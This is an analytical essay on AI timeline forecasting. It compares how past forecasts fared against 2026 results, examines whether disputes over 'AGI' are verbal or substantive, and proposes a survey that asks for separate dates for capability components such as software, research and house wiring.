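| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

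The FrontierMath result settles part of a disagreement among LEAP's experts. The 23% who expected AI to score at least 90% by 2030 were right, and it reached that score more than three years early. Even Todd, who had forecast 97% for 2030, expected only 32% by the end of 2026.

The programming result is less impressive than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* credits GPT-5.2 with 33%, which a reader pointed out means solving five of 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Each problem adds almost seven percentage points to the score. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. Forecasters had disagreed about this test too. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, nearly double the median expert's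 forecast.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and their six-month predictions typically took six to 18 months to come true. "AI 2027", which many readers considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts. Events moved at 70–90% of the pace it predicted. Todd's review is informal, and he chose which forecasts to include. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Someone whose milestone requires such effects has therefore seen much less progress toward it than someone whose milestone depends on test scores.

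### Same forecast for 2026, different dates for eight-hour tasks

Forecasts of METR's measurements show that groups can agree about the near future and still give very different dates for a later milestone. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked what length of software task AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. But experts expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, superforecasters in 2028 and the public in 2037.

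Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings. If "2030" means the middle of that year, the experts' two medians imply that task length doubles about every 34 months. The superforecasters' medians imply about 15 months, and the public's more than seven years. These figures are rough because the medians for the two questions may come from different people. But all three groups considered the same tasks and success rate, so the nine-year gap between the superforecasters and the public must come mostly from different beliefs about the pace of progress.

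All three implied rates are much slower than the recent trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete with 50% success doubles about every 3.6 months. If the 80% figure grew that fast from its May level, it would pass eight hours before the end of 2026.

The measurements themselves are uncertain, however. In January, when the best model could complete five-hour tasks about half the time, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) described her forecast as much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours, not far above her original median. METR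 had added new, harder tasks in the meantime, so it is hard to say whether progress slowed after March or the March estimate was too high.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that errors in the human completion times could move the time horizon estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changes by less than 10%. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date for eight-hour tasks by four or five months, much less than the nine-year difference between the superforecasters and the public.

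The choice of tasks matters more. METR's tasks have a clear way to check the answer, unlike much real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the task length AI can handle with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimated task lengths are 33 times those AI manages at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A factor of 33 corresponds to about 18 months of progress at METR's rate, or longer if AI improves more slowly at real work, as Naam argues. The benchmark figures are partly extrapolated, so the true ratios may differ. Even so, two people forecasting "eight-hour software tasks" could give dates years apart because one has benchmark problems in mind and the other a day of ordinary work.

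METR has begun to test work that requires more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Tasks from the AI Impacts surveys

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, to take the longest of the 39 tasks. Their pooled date was 2050. AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers the same question in December 2024, and Todd reports a median of about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an internal model's solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The 2023 forecast was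 24 years too late, and the 2024 forecast was about 28 years too late.

AI also seems to have largely achieved the task of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, 19 years before the forecast date of 2045. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. A strict reader might not count this task as achieved yet, though, because solving problems that other people have posed doesn't show that AI can choose which theorems are worth proving.

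Respondents were wrong about the order as well as the dates. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 2040, ten years before it solved a famous open problem, but it solved such a problem first, and electricians still do the wiring. Todd was also surprised, as he had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights.

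When one capability arrives early, disagreement between forecasters can shrink or grow. Suppose two people both forecast HLMI for 2050, one because they expected mathematics to be the last component to arrive and the other because they expected robots to be. When AI solves the mathematical problem in 2026, the first person's forecast moves to the date of the next-slowest component, perhaps 2035, while the second person's stays at 2050. Their forecasts now differ by 15 years, though neither has changed the definition or their forecast for robots.

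Analysts can check a forecast for 2050 in 2026 only if the event has already happened, so the long-range forecasts they can score today are all ones that were too late. These two tasks therefore don't show that all of the survey's dates are decades too late. Forecasts of what will have happened by a fixed date don't have this selection bias, and most of the tournament and LEAP results above are of that type.

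### Claims that AGI already exists

The September 2026 claims that AGI had arrived were about GPT-6 Astra, a system people could already use. Forecasts of future capabilities could no longer explain the disagreement, although people could still differ about what the system could do.

On a podcast in March, Jensen Huang had described AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, as Roytburg (2026) recounts in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. His September post didn't mention that standard. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build such a company, but that this remains hypothetical until it does.

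Before the release, Greg Brockman told Thompson, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, 2026, quoted by the AGI Society). Bu Shuqing of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports a fuller passage, in which Brockman said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. This is partly a prediction about how people will use the term AGI, like LEAP's question about what its panel will decide.

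The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that the models are astounding but that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had recently asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. His experience with GPT-5.6 is not direct evidence about Astra. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularized the term AGI, had used Astra itself. He told Musser that it was faster than him but did only things he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

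### Comparing one system with many tests

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. Some involve conversation or original work, while others, such as the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, require a body. For Turing's imitation game, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the other proposed abilities.

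Even a precise score can depend on which software is counted as part of the system. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the higher figure. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, warns that a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI.

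The AGI Society also points out that a different OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes solution. Astra helped formalize and check it. The solution can count toward a milestone if it is credited to "AI" in general, but it cannot be credited to Astra under a definition that requires one system to do everything, as Metaculus's does.

Abilities also arrive unevenly within one system. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics on an index that combines many benchmarks, but 164 for software engineering, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested later models on tasks taken from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None of the six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch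 expects of its employees.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI claims, answered Huang with a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The tasks include writing a screenplay good enough for an Oscar and mastering a new video game within hours. Marcus and Brundage would take success on any eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. Passing eight is much easier than passing all ten. A system with an independent 80% chance of passing each task would pass all ten 11% of the time and at least eight 68% of the time.

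### The same dispute without the word "AGI"

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for such arguments in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for another sentence they still disagree about that is part of their original argument. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. If they can't, it was probably verbal.

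William James gave a classic example of a verbal dispute. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes around the squirrel. They have nothing left to argue about once they stop saying "go around" and describe where he walks and which way the squirrel faces.

Much of the disagreement between Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Joscha Bach seems to be about what counts as AGI. Only Agüera y Arcas counts large language models as AGI, but both could accept that these models can attempt almost any task in words and that they need far more text than a person does. In a timeline survey, Agüera y Arcas would put AGI in the past and Bach would put it in the future, although there is little disagreement in their published remarks about what current models do.

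Even if Halperin and Huang avoided the word "AGI", they could still disagree about whether Astra could set up and run a billion-dollar company, or how long it can work without supervision. Halperin also expects that if AI were about to make the economy grow much faster, real interest rates would rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. A forecast of 10% growth would imply real rates near 10%, and investors are not pricing in anything like that. Huang took no position on growth or interest rates in the post, so Halperin may be partly disagreeing with other people.

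Goertzel's remark about creativity is harder to classify. Someone might reply that an AI that solves famous open problems is obviously creative. If Goertzel meant something else by "a creative spark", the two sides would have to drop that phrase too and say, for example, whether AI can find an important new research question without a person's help. People often replace one vague term with another, so a short exchange in the press can't show whether a substantive disagreement remains.

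None of these people took part in such an exercise. Their remarks are brief, and they might also disagree on points they didn't have space to mention.

### Arguing about what the word should mean

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013) that a dispute about a word can still be worth having. In one of their examples, sports fans argue about whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was an athlete. The fans agree on everything the horse did and may just mean different things by "athlete". But calling someone an athlete honors them, so the fans are in effect arguing about who deserves that honor. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, an argument about how people should use a word.

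Calling a system "AGI" also has practical consequences. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Marcus asked whether Huang, whose company sells the chips that trained Astra, had a financial incentive to say that AGI had arrived. Musser observes that researchers used to redraw the boundary between humans and machines after each advance to keep the two apart, while AI companies now try to erase it.

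Plunkett and Sundell's argument therefore limits what Chalmers's test can show. Even if Agüera y Arcas and Bach agreed on every fact about language models, they might still disagree about whether the ability to learn from little data is important enough to belong in the definition. That would be a real disagreement about what matters, but not about when any capability will arrive, so in a timeline survey it would still count as definitional.

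### Whether the exact threshold matters

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares the vagueness of AGI to a long drive toward a loosely described destination. A driver hundreds of miles away can set off in roughly the right direction without knowing the exact address, but the address matters much more near the end of the drive.

The same gap between definitions matters more when the milestone is near. Suppose AI will be able to do office work ten years before it can do home repair. If office work is 40 years away, a definition that requires only office work will be met in 40 years and one that requires both in 50, and few people would plan differently for the two. If office work is one year away, the waits are one year and 11 years, and many people would plan differently. This helps to explain why the argument over the word became so heated in 2026, when AI already met some definitions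 and was clearly far from meeting others.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects on the world, so companies and governments could not decide what to do just from knowing that someone has built AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was unmistakably a new kind of weapon once it worked. An AI system's effects depend on how people use it and how much power they give it, and companies may need decades to reorganize their work around it. On this view, better definitions would make forecast dates more comparable but not much more useful.

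Events in 2026 fit part of their argument. Huang's announcement did not settle whether AGI existed, and although AI had passed many tests years ahead of the forecasts, its effects on GDP and employment were still small. Those small effects are weak evidence about the longer term, since even very disruptive technology could take more than a few months to change national statistics. "AI 2027" does predict rapid consequences once AI fully automates AI research. But a system could cross that threshold and still not meet the definition of HLMI, because it might be unable to wire a house.

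## Ways to split the milestone in future surveys

Asking respondents for separate dates for AI research and house wiring would show which of them expect one long before the other. Researchers have already tried several ways of splitting a milestone, usually one at a time, and a future survey could combine them.

### Scoring ten abilities separately

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of mental ability test results. Each ability is worth 10% of the score, and an AI that scores 100% counts as AGI. The abilities divide into smaller ones with their own weights. Mathematics, for example, consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability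 and calculus, worth 2% each.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
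| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The score for storing long-term memories did not rise at all, so extrapolating it gives no date for that ability, and the total can't reach 100% without it. A forecaster who looks only at the total would miss this, because the total would reach 100% before 2030 if it kept rising at the same pace.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, and recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. If the total were the score of the weakest ability, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero.

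*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the people who define AGI can't easily adjust the list to get the verdict they want, because it comes from an established theory. But they still have to choose the weights, the combination rule and how to treat memory. The definition also leaves open whether a system has to do these things only when someone prompts it.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability, so a system that scored 57% on the cognitive half and zero on the sensorimotor half would score 28.5% overall. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the body. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that this choice excludes six of the 16 broad abilities listed by Kevin McGrew, a psychologist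 and one of Hendrycks's co-authors.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind also drew on psychology and neuroscience to produce another list of ten abilities. According to a summary by Enterprise DNA (2026), their list includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), none of which is a separate ability on the other list. The DeepMind list has no separate entries for mathematics, general knowledge or speed. Two surveys that both refer to "ten cognitive abilities" could therefore define different milestones.

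The published scores are more than a year old. The project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, gives the same two totals in its summary, and *A minimal dynamical model*, from November 2026, still uses the 2025 figures. These scores are of little use for judging newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra. Anyone can grade a newer model by hand, because the definition describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, but two graders may give it different scores.

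A timeline survey could ask when AI will get full marks for each of the ten abilities. A respondent who answers consistently would then give a date for a score of 100% that is no earlier than the latest of those ten dates.

### Separating quality from breadth

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an earlier scheme, "Levels of AGI", which treats quality and breadth as separate scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) give the scheme's thresholds.

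| Level | How well the system performs |
|---|---|
| Emerging | As well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least as well as the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least as well as the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every person |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a narrow virtuoso, while the language models of 2024 reached only the lowest general level. To count as general, a system has to reach the threshold on "most" tasks, which leaves the same ambiguity as older definitions of AGI.

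The scale makes existing survey questions easier to compare. Zhang and colleagues asked about machines that outperform the median paid worker, which is roughly the competent level. LEAP's definition uses the 90th percentile of professionals, which is the expert level.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to treating generality as all or nothing, and propose five levels for it too. A survey could combine the two scales by asking for four dates: when AI will be competent at most tasks, competent at nearly all, expert at most, and expert at nearly all. A respondent whose date is three years later for expert than for competent performance, but 20 years later for nearly all tasks than for most, expects the last few tasks to be the main obstacle.

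### Putting milestones in order

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a series of milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
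| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceeds the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds its median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

A company can't automate all AI research without automating the coding, so no consistent forecast puts a Superhuman AI Researcher before an Automated Coder. The step between the two depends mostly on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The step from there to top-expert-dominating AI depends on how easily AI can master other fields. Separate dates for the three milestones therefore show at which step two forecasters disagree.

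In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and their simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so they evidently expected it to follow quickly.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) replies that most of the disagreement is about that next step. People with longer timelines usually expect progress outside AI research to depend on things such as collecting data in other fields. METR's estimate that Anthropic has sped up, which prompted the new forecasts, is not evidence for or against this view.

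Tadepalli also doubts that AI is speeding up research as much as some analyses suggest. If it made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers to keep its best models. OpenAI's researchers answered a similar question about their own work, and their answers imply a speedup of only about 1.3 times. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project therefore disagree about both steps, and a single date for top-expert-dominating AI would not show how much of their disagreement comes from each.

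Forecasters who share a definition can also agree about the near future but disagree about what happens if progress stalls. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives three members' forecasts for Automated Coder as of August 2026.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
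| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Their median dates are just over two years apart, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. One of Kokotajlo's colleagues at the AI Futures Project thinks that, apart from the settings of their model, the biggest difference between them is intuition. Kokotajlo feels that recent progress in coding agents is leading to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while the colleague feels it will take longer.

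A single date can also mislead readers about what a forecaster believes. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. A survey should therefore ask for at least three points on each person's probability curve for the main milestone.

People may also need a chance to correct their answers. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's update for the first quarter of 2026 said their views were between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After checking the numbers, the commenter said they were close to Lifland on both milestones, but with an earlier date for automated coding and a later one for top-expert-dominating AI.

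The main weakness of this series for a general survey is that it leaves out physical work. The project also warns that its model only very roughly translates ability at AI research into ability at everything else.

### Drawing a curve for each person

A survey can ask about the same milestone at several thresholds instead of adding components. *Forecasting Transformative AI* did this in 2018 with 50%, 90% and 99% of human tasks. Plotting one person's three dates shows how much harder that person expects the last tasks to be.

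If the survey also asks when "AGI" will arrive, without defining it, the curve shows roughly what each person means by the word. Suppose someone expects AI to do 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50, and expects AGI in 35. That person's AGI can do between 90% and 99% of tasks. Someone with the same curve who expects AGI in 12 years has a much easier definition, so the 23-year gap between them comes from their definitions. But if two people both expect AGI when AI can do 90% of tasks, and one expects that in 15 years and the other in 40, they disagree about how soon AI will be that capable.

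Analysts should compare each person's own dates before averaging. In the 2018 survey, the median wait doubled between 90% and 99%, but the mean wait rose only from 65 years to 78. The two means cover different people, because the analysis left out the "never" answers, which were more common at 99%.

The survey has to specify how to count tasks, for example by hours worked, because a system that can do 90% of task types could cover only 60% of working hours. Half of the respondents should see the thresholds from highest to lowest, in case people space out their dates just because the questions get harder. Surveys could also split the milestone by price, asking when AI will do a job at ten times the human wage, at the same wage, and at a tenth of it.

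### Existence, use and effects

Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. They don't say how much use counts as wide or how large the effects must be, so a survey would have to add thresholds. For bookkeeping, it could ask when a system will first be able to do the job, when AI will do a quarter of all bookkeeping hours in a country, and when the number of bookkeepers there will have fallen by a quarter.

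Forecasters can agree on when the first stage will happen but differ by decades on the last. Sarma and colleagues note that American manufacturing productivity rose two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They add that a sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own adoption. Two forecasters could both expect AI bookkeepers in 2028, but one who has electricity in mind could expect employment to fall in 2055, while one who has ChatGPT in mind could expect it to fall in 2031.

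The stage that matters depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to capabilities, because a dangerous capability can do harm before many people use it. They argue that labor policy can wait for economic effects. They also cite exercises from 2024 in which participants' policy recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

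The first stage is the hardest to check, because a company may keep a system to itself and tests may not show how well it does real work. Asking about all three stages also triples the number of dates respondents must estimate, so a survey might ask about all three for only one or two components.

### Asking "what if"

A conditional question asks what people would expect if something else had already happened. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within one year of an Automated Coder, and a 60% chance within three years. Someone who expected automated coding ten years later than Lifland could answer the same question, and any difference between their answers would come from their views about what happens after automated coding.

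Researchers can't find a forecaster's median wait between two milestones by subtracting one median date from the other. Suppose a forecaster sees three equally likely futures. AI automates coding in 2028 and top-expert-dominating AI follows in 2038 in the first, while the dates are 2030 and 2031 in the second and 2040 and 2042 in the third. The median dates are 2030 and 2038, which are eight years apart, but the median wait is only two years.

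A conditional question must either say when the event happens or ask only about the wait that follows. If AI could wire a house by 2028, progress in robotics must have been very fast, and other abilities would probably arrive early too. If it couldn't do so until 2060, that would suggest slow progress. Small changes to a condition can also matter. When Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, their model gave a median of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Also assuming a factor of 1.2 in May made the forecast later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months was slower than the model typically produced.

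Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to use conditional questions about policy and investment. Officials who hear that an event has a 20% chance don't learn whether anything they do would change that chance. But nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true.

### A proposed survey

The following design is an untested proposal that combines these methods with the random assignment AI Impacts used. All respondents would see the same six components.

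| Component | What AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Software | Finish a project that takes a programmer a month |
| Original research | Choose a question and produce a publishable answer |
| Management | Run a small office for three months |
| Learning on the job | Start an unfamiliar office job and improve as fast as a new employee |
| Nursing | Work a full shift on a hospital ward |
| House wiring | Install the wiring in a new home |

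Each component is met once an AI system exists that can do the work at least as well as the median person paid to do it, at no greater cost. The list includes learning on the job because long-term memory was GPT-5's weakest ability, and nursing because the 39 tasks in the AI Impacts survey included no patient care.

The questions would come in this order:

1. Each respondent dates one milestone, which the software picks at random. The options are "AGI" without a definition, AI that meets the first four components, and AI that meets all six. Respondents give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.
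2. Respondents see the six components in random order and give a median date for each, or answer "already exists" or "never". For the one they expect last, they also give 10% and 90% dates.
3. They tick the components that an AI would need before they would call it AGI. They can add and date one that is missing.
4. The software takes the ticked component with the latest date and asks about the others. For example: "Suppose AI can wire a house by 2042. What is the chance that it can also do everything else you ticked by then?"
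5. Everyone dates AGI in their own sense of the word.
6. The software shows the date that their answers about components imply. They can then change any answer, and the researchers keep both versions.

The fourth question removes the need to assume that the components are independent. Suppose a respondent ticks all six and gives house wiring a 50% chance by 2042 and a 90% chance by 2065. If the answer to the fourth question is 80%, the chance of all six by 2042 is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, so the implied median is later than 2042. If the 80% stayed constant, the chance of all six would reach 50% when the chance of house wiring reached 62.5%. On a straight line between the two dates, that happens in about 2049. The other components will probably become more likely over time, so the implied median is between 2042 and 2049.

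If this person's own date for AGI is 2036, it contradicts their date for house wiring, whatever their other answers are. Perhaps they forgot about house wiring when thinking of AGI as a whole, or ticked it only because it was on the list. If the date is 2060, the list may be missing something, or the person may have added years because the whole sounds harder than its parts. The changes people make in the last step would help distinguish these explanations.

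### Telling the two kinds of disagreement apart

Because every respondent dates every component, researchers can calculate each person's date for the milestone under everyone else's definition. The invented example below has three people and three components and, for simplicity, treats the respondents' dates as certain.

| Respondent | Requires for AGI | Own definition | Software only | Software and research | All three |
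|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Software | 2028 | 2028 | 2031 | 2040 |
| Emil | Software and research | 2036 | 2030 | 2036 | 2044 |
| Fay | Software, research and house wiring | 2052 | 2031 | 2034 | 2052 |
| **Average gap between two people** | | **16 years** | **2 years** | **3.3 years** | **8 years** |

Two respondents' forecasts are 16 years apart on average when each uses their own definition, but only 2 to 8 years apart when they share one, so most of this group's disagreement comes from their definitions. If the gap had stayed near 16 years under every shared definition, it would have meant they disagreed about capabilities. With hundreds of respondents, researchers could split the variance of the same grid.

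This calculation relies on respondents knowing what they mean by AGI. The randomly assigned milestones can be used to check this, because respondents give dates for them before seeing the list.

| Result | What it would indicate |
|---|---|
| People give similar dates for each component but tick different ones | Definitional disagreement |
| People tick the same components but give very different dates for them | Capability disagreement |
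| Dates vary much less within each defined milestone than for undefined "AGI" | Definitional disagreement |
| Dates vary as much within each defined milestone as for undefined "AGI" | Capability disagreement, unless people read the same definition differently |
| Some people say a component already exists and others put it decades away | An unclear threshold, or different beliefs about current systems |

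If the average date barely changes with the assigned milestone, even though the dates the same people give for the components imply that it should, people probably answer questions about AGI from a general impression. A clearer definition alone would then do little to make published dates comparable.

The number of respondents needed depends on how much they disagree. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the wait for HLMI was about seven times as long at the 85th percentile as at the 15th. If answers varied as much here, about 200 people per milestone would be enough to estimate the ratio between two milestones' typical waits to within about 20%. Three milestones would require about 600 people.

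### Keeping the survey short

The design asks for 13 numbers, one set of ticks and an optional extra component. AI Impacts asked for about as much from respondents who dated HLMI and four tasks with three numbers each, but the questions here are harder. Of the 203 people who responded to the 2018 survey about shares of tasks, 164 finished it, so about a fifth dropped out. If people who find such questions meaningless are the most likely to quit, the remaining answers will make the definitions look clearer than they are.

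Researchers need everyone's date for every component, so they could not give each person a random selection of tasks, as AI Impacts does. Cutting the list to four components would be better than showing people different ones. A smaller group could answer a longer version and explain their choices. In the 2018 survey, 54 people wrote 119 optional comments.

### Choosing components that last

Any short list of components will leave out one that someone considers important. Before the survey, researchers could ask people with early forecasts and people with late ones which component they consider most important, and include suggestions from both groups. If many respondents then add the same missing component, researchers should include it in the next list.

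A list can also suggest requirements that respondents would not have thought of themselves. Someone who had never considered nursing part of AGI may tick it because a researcher evidently thought it was relevant. One way to check for this is to include an item that hardly anyone would require, such as playing professional football, and see how many people tick it.

Test scores leave little room for interpretation when used as components of a milestone, but Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high to be distinguished. Some models have also been trained on the questions. A survey based on today's tests might need to replace half of its components before the next round, and nobody could then tell whether forecast dates had changed because respondents had changed their minds or because the questions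 were different.

This design describes the work instead of a test, so its components last longer. Hendrycks and colleagues take a similar approach and usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. Someone still has to judge whether AI can run an office, so the researchers should name the judges and publish their instructions before anyone makes a forecast. The judges could use fresh or secret test questions each time, while the description of the component stays the same.

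### Why one overall question should stay

Surveys that ask about components should also keep the question about the whole milestone. AI Impacts has asked about HLMI in almost the same words since 2016, and dropping the question would make it much harder to see how researchers' views have changed. The overall question also covers abilities that no list of components includes. A respondent may have good reasons to expect a long delay without being able to name the component that will cause it.

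A date calculated from components will be too late if the respondent is reluctant to give probabilities above 80%, even when there is only one conditional question. Asking for the overall date directly avoids this problem, but respondents may forget the slowest component, so neither date can reliably correct the other.

The overall question takes less than a minute to answer, and readers will want a single year. Researchers should publish that year with the milestone's exact definition, the date that the components imply, and the component that respondents most often expected last. Readers who think house wiring is irrelevant to AGI could then look up the date for the milestone without it.
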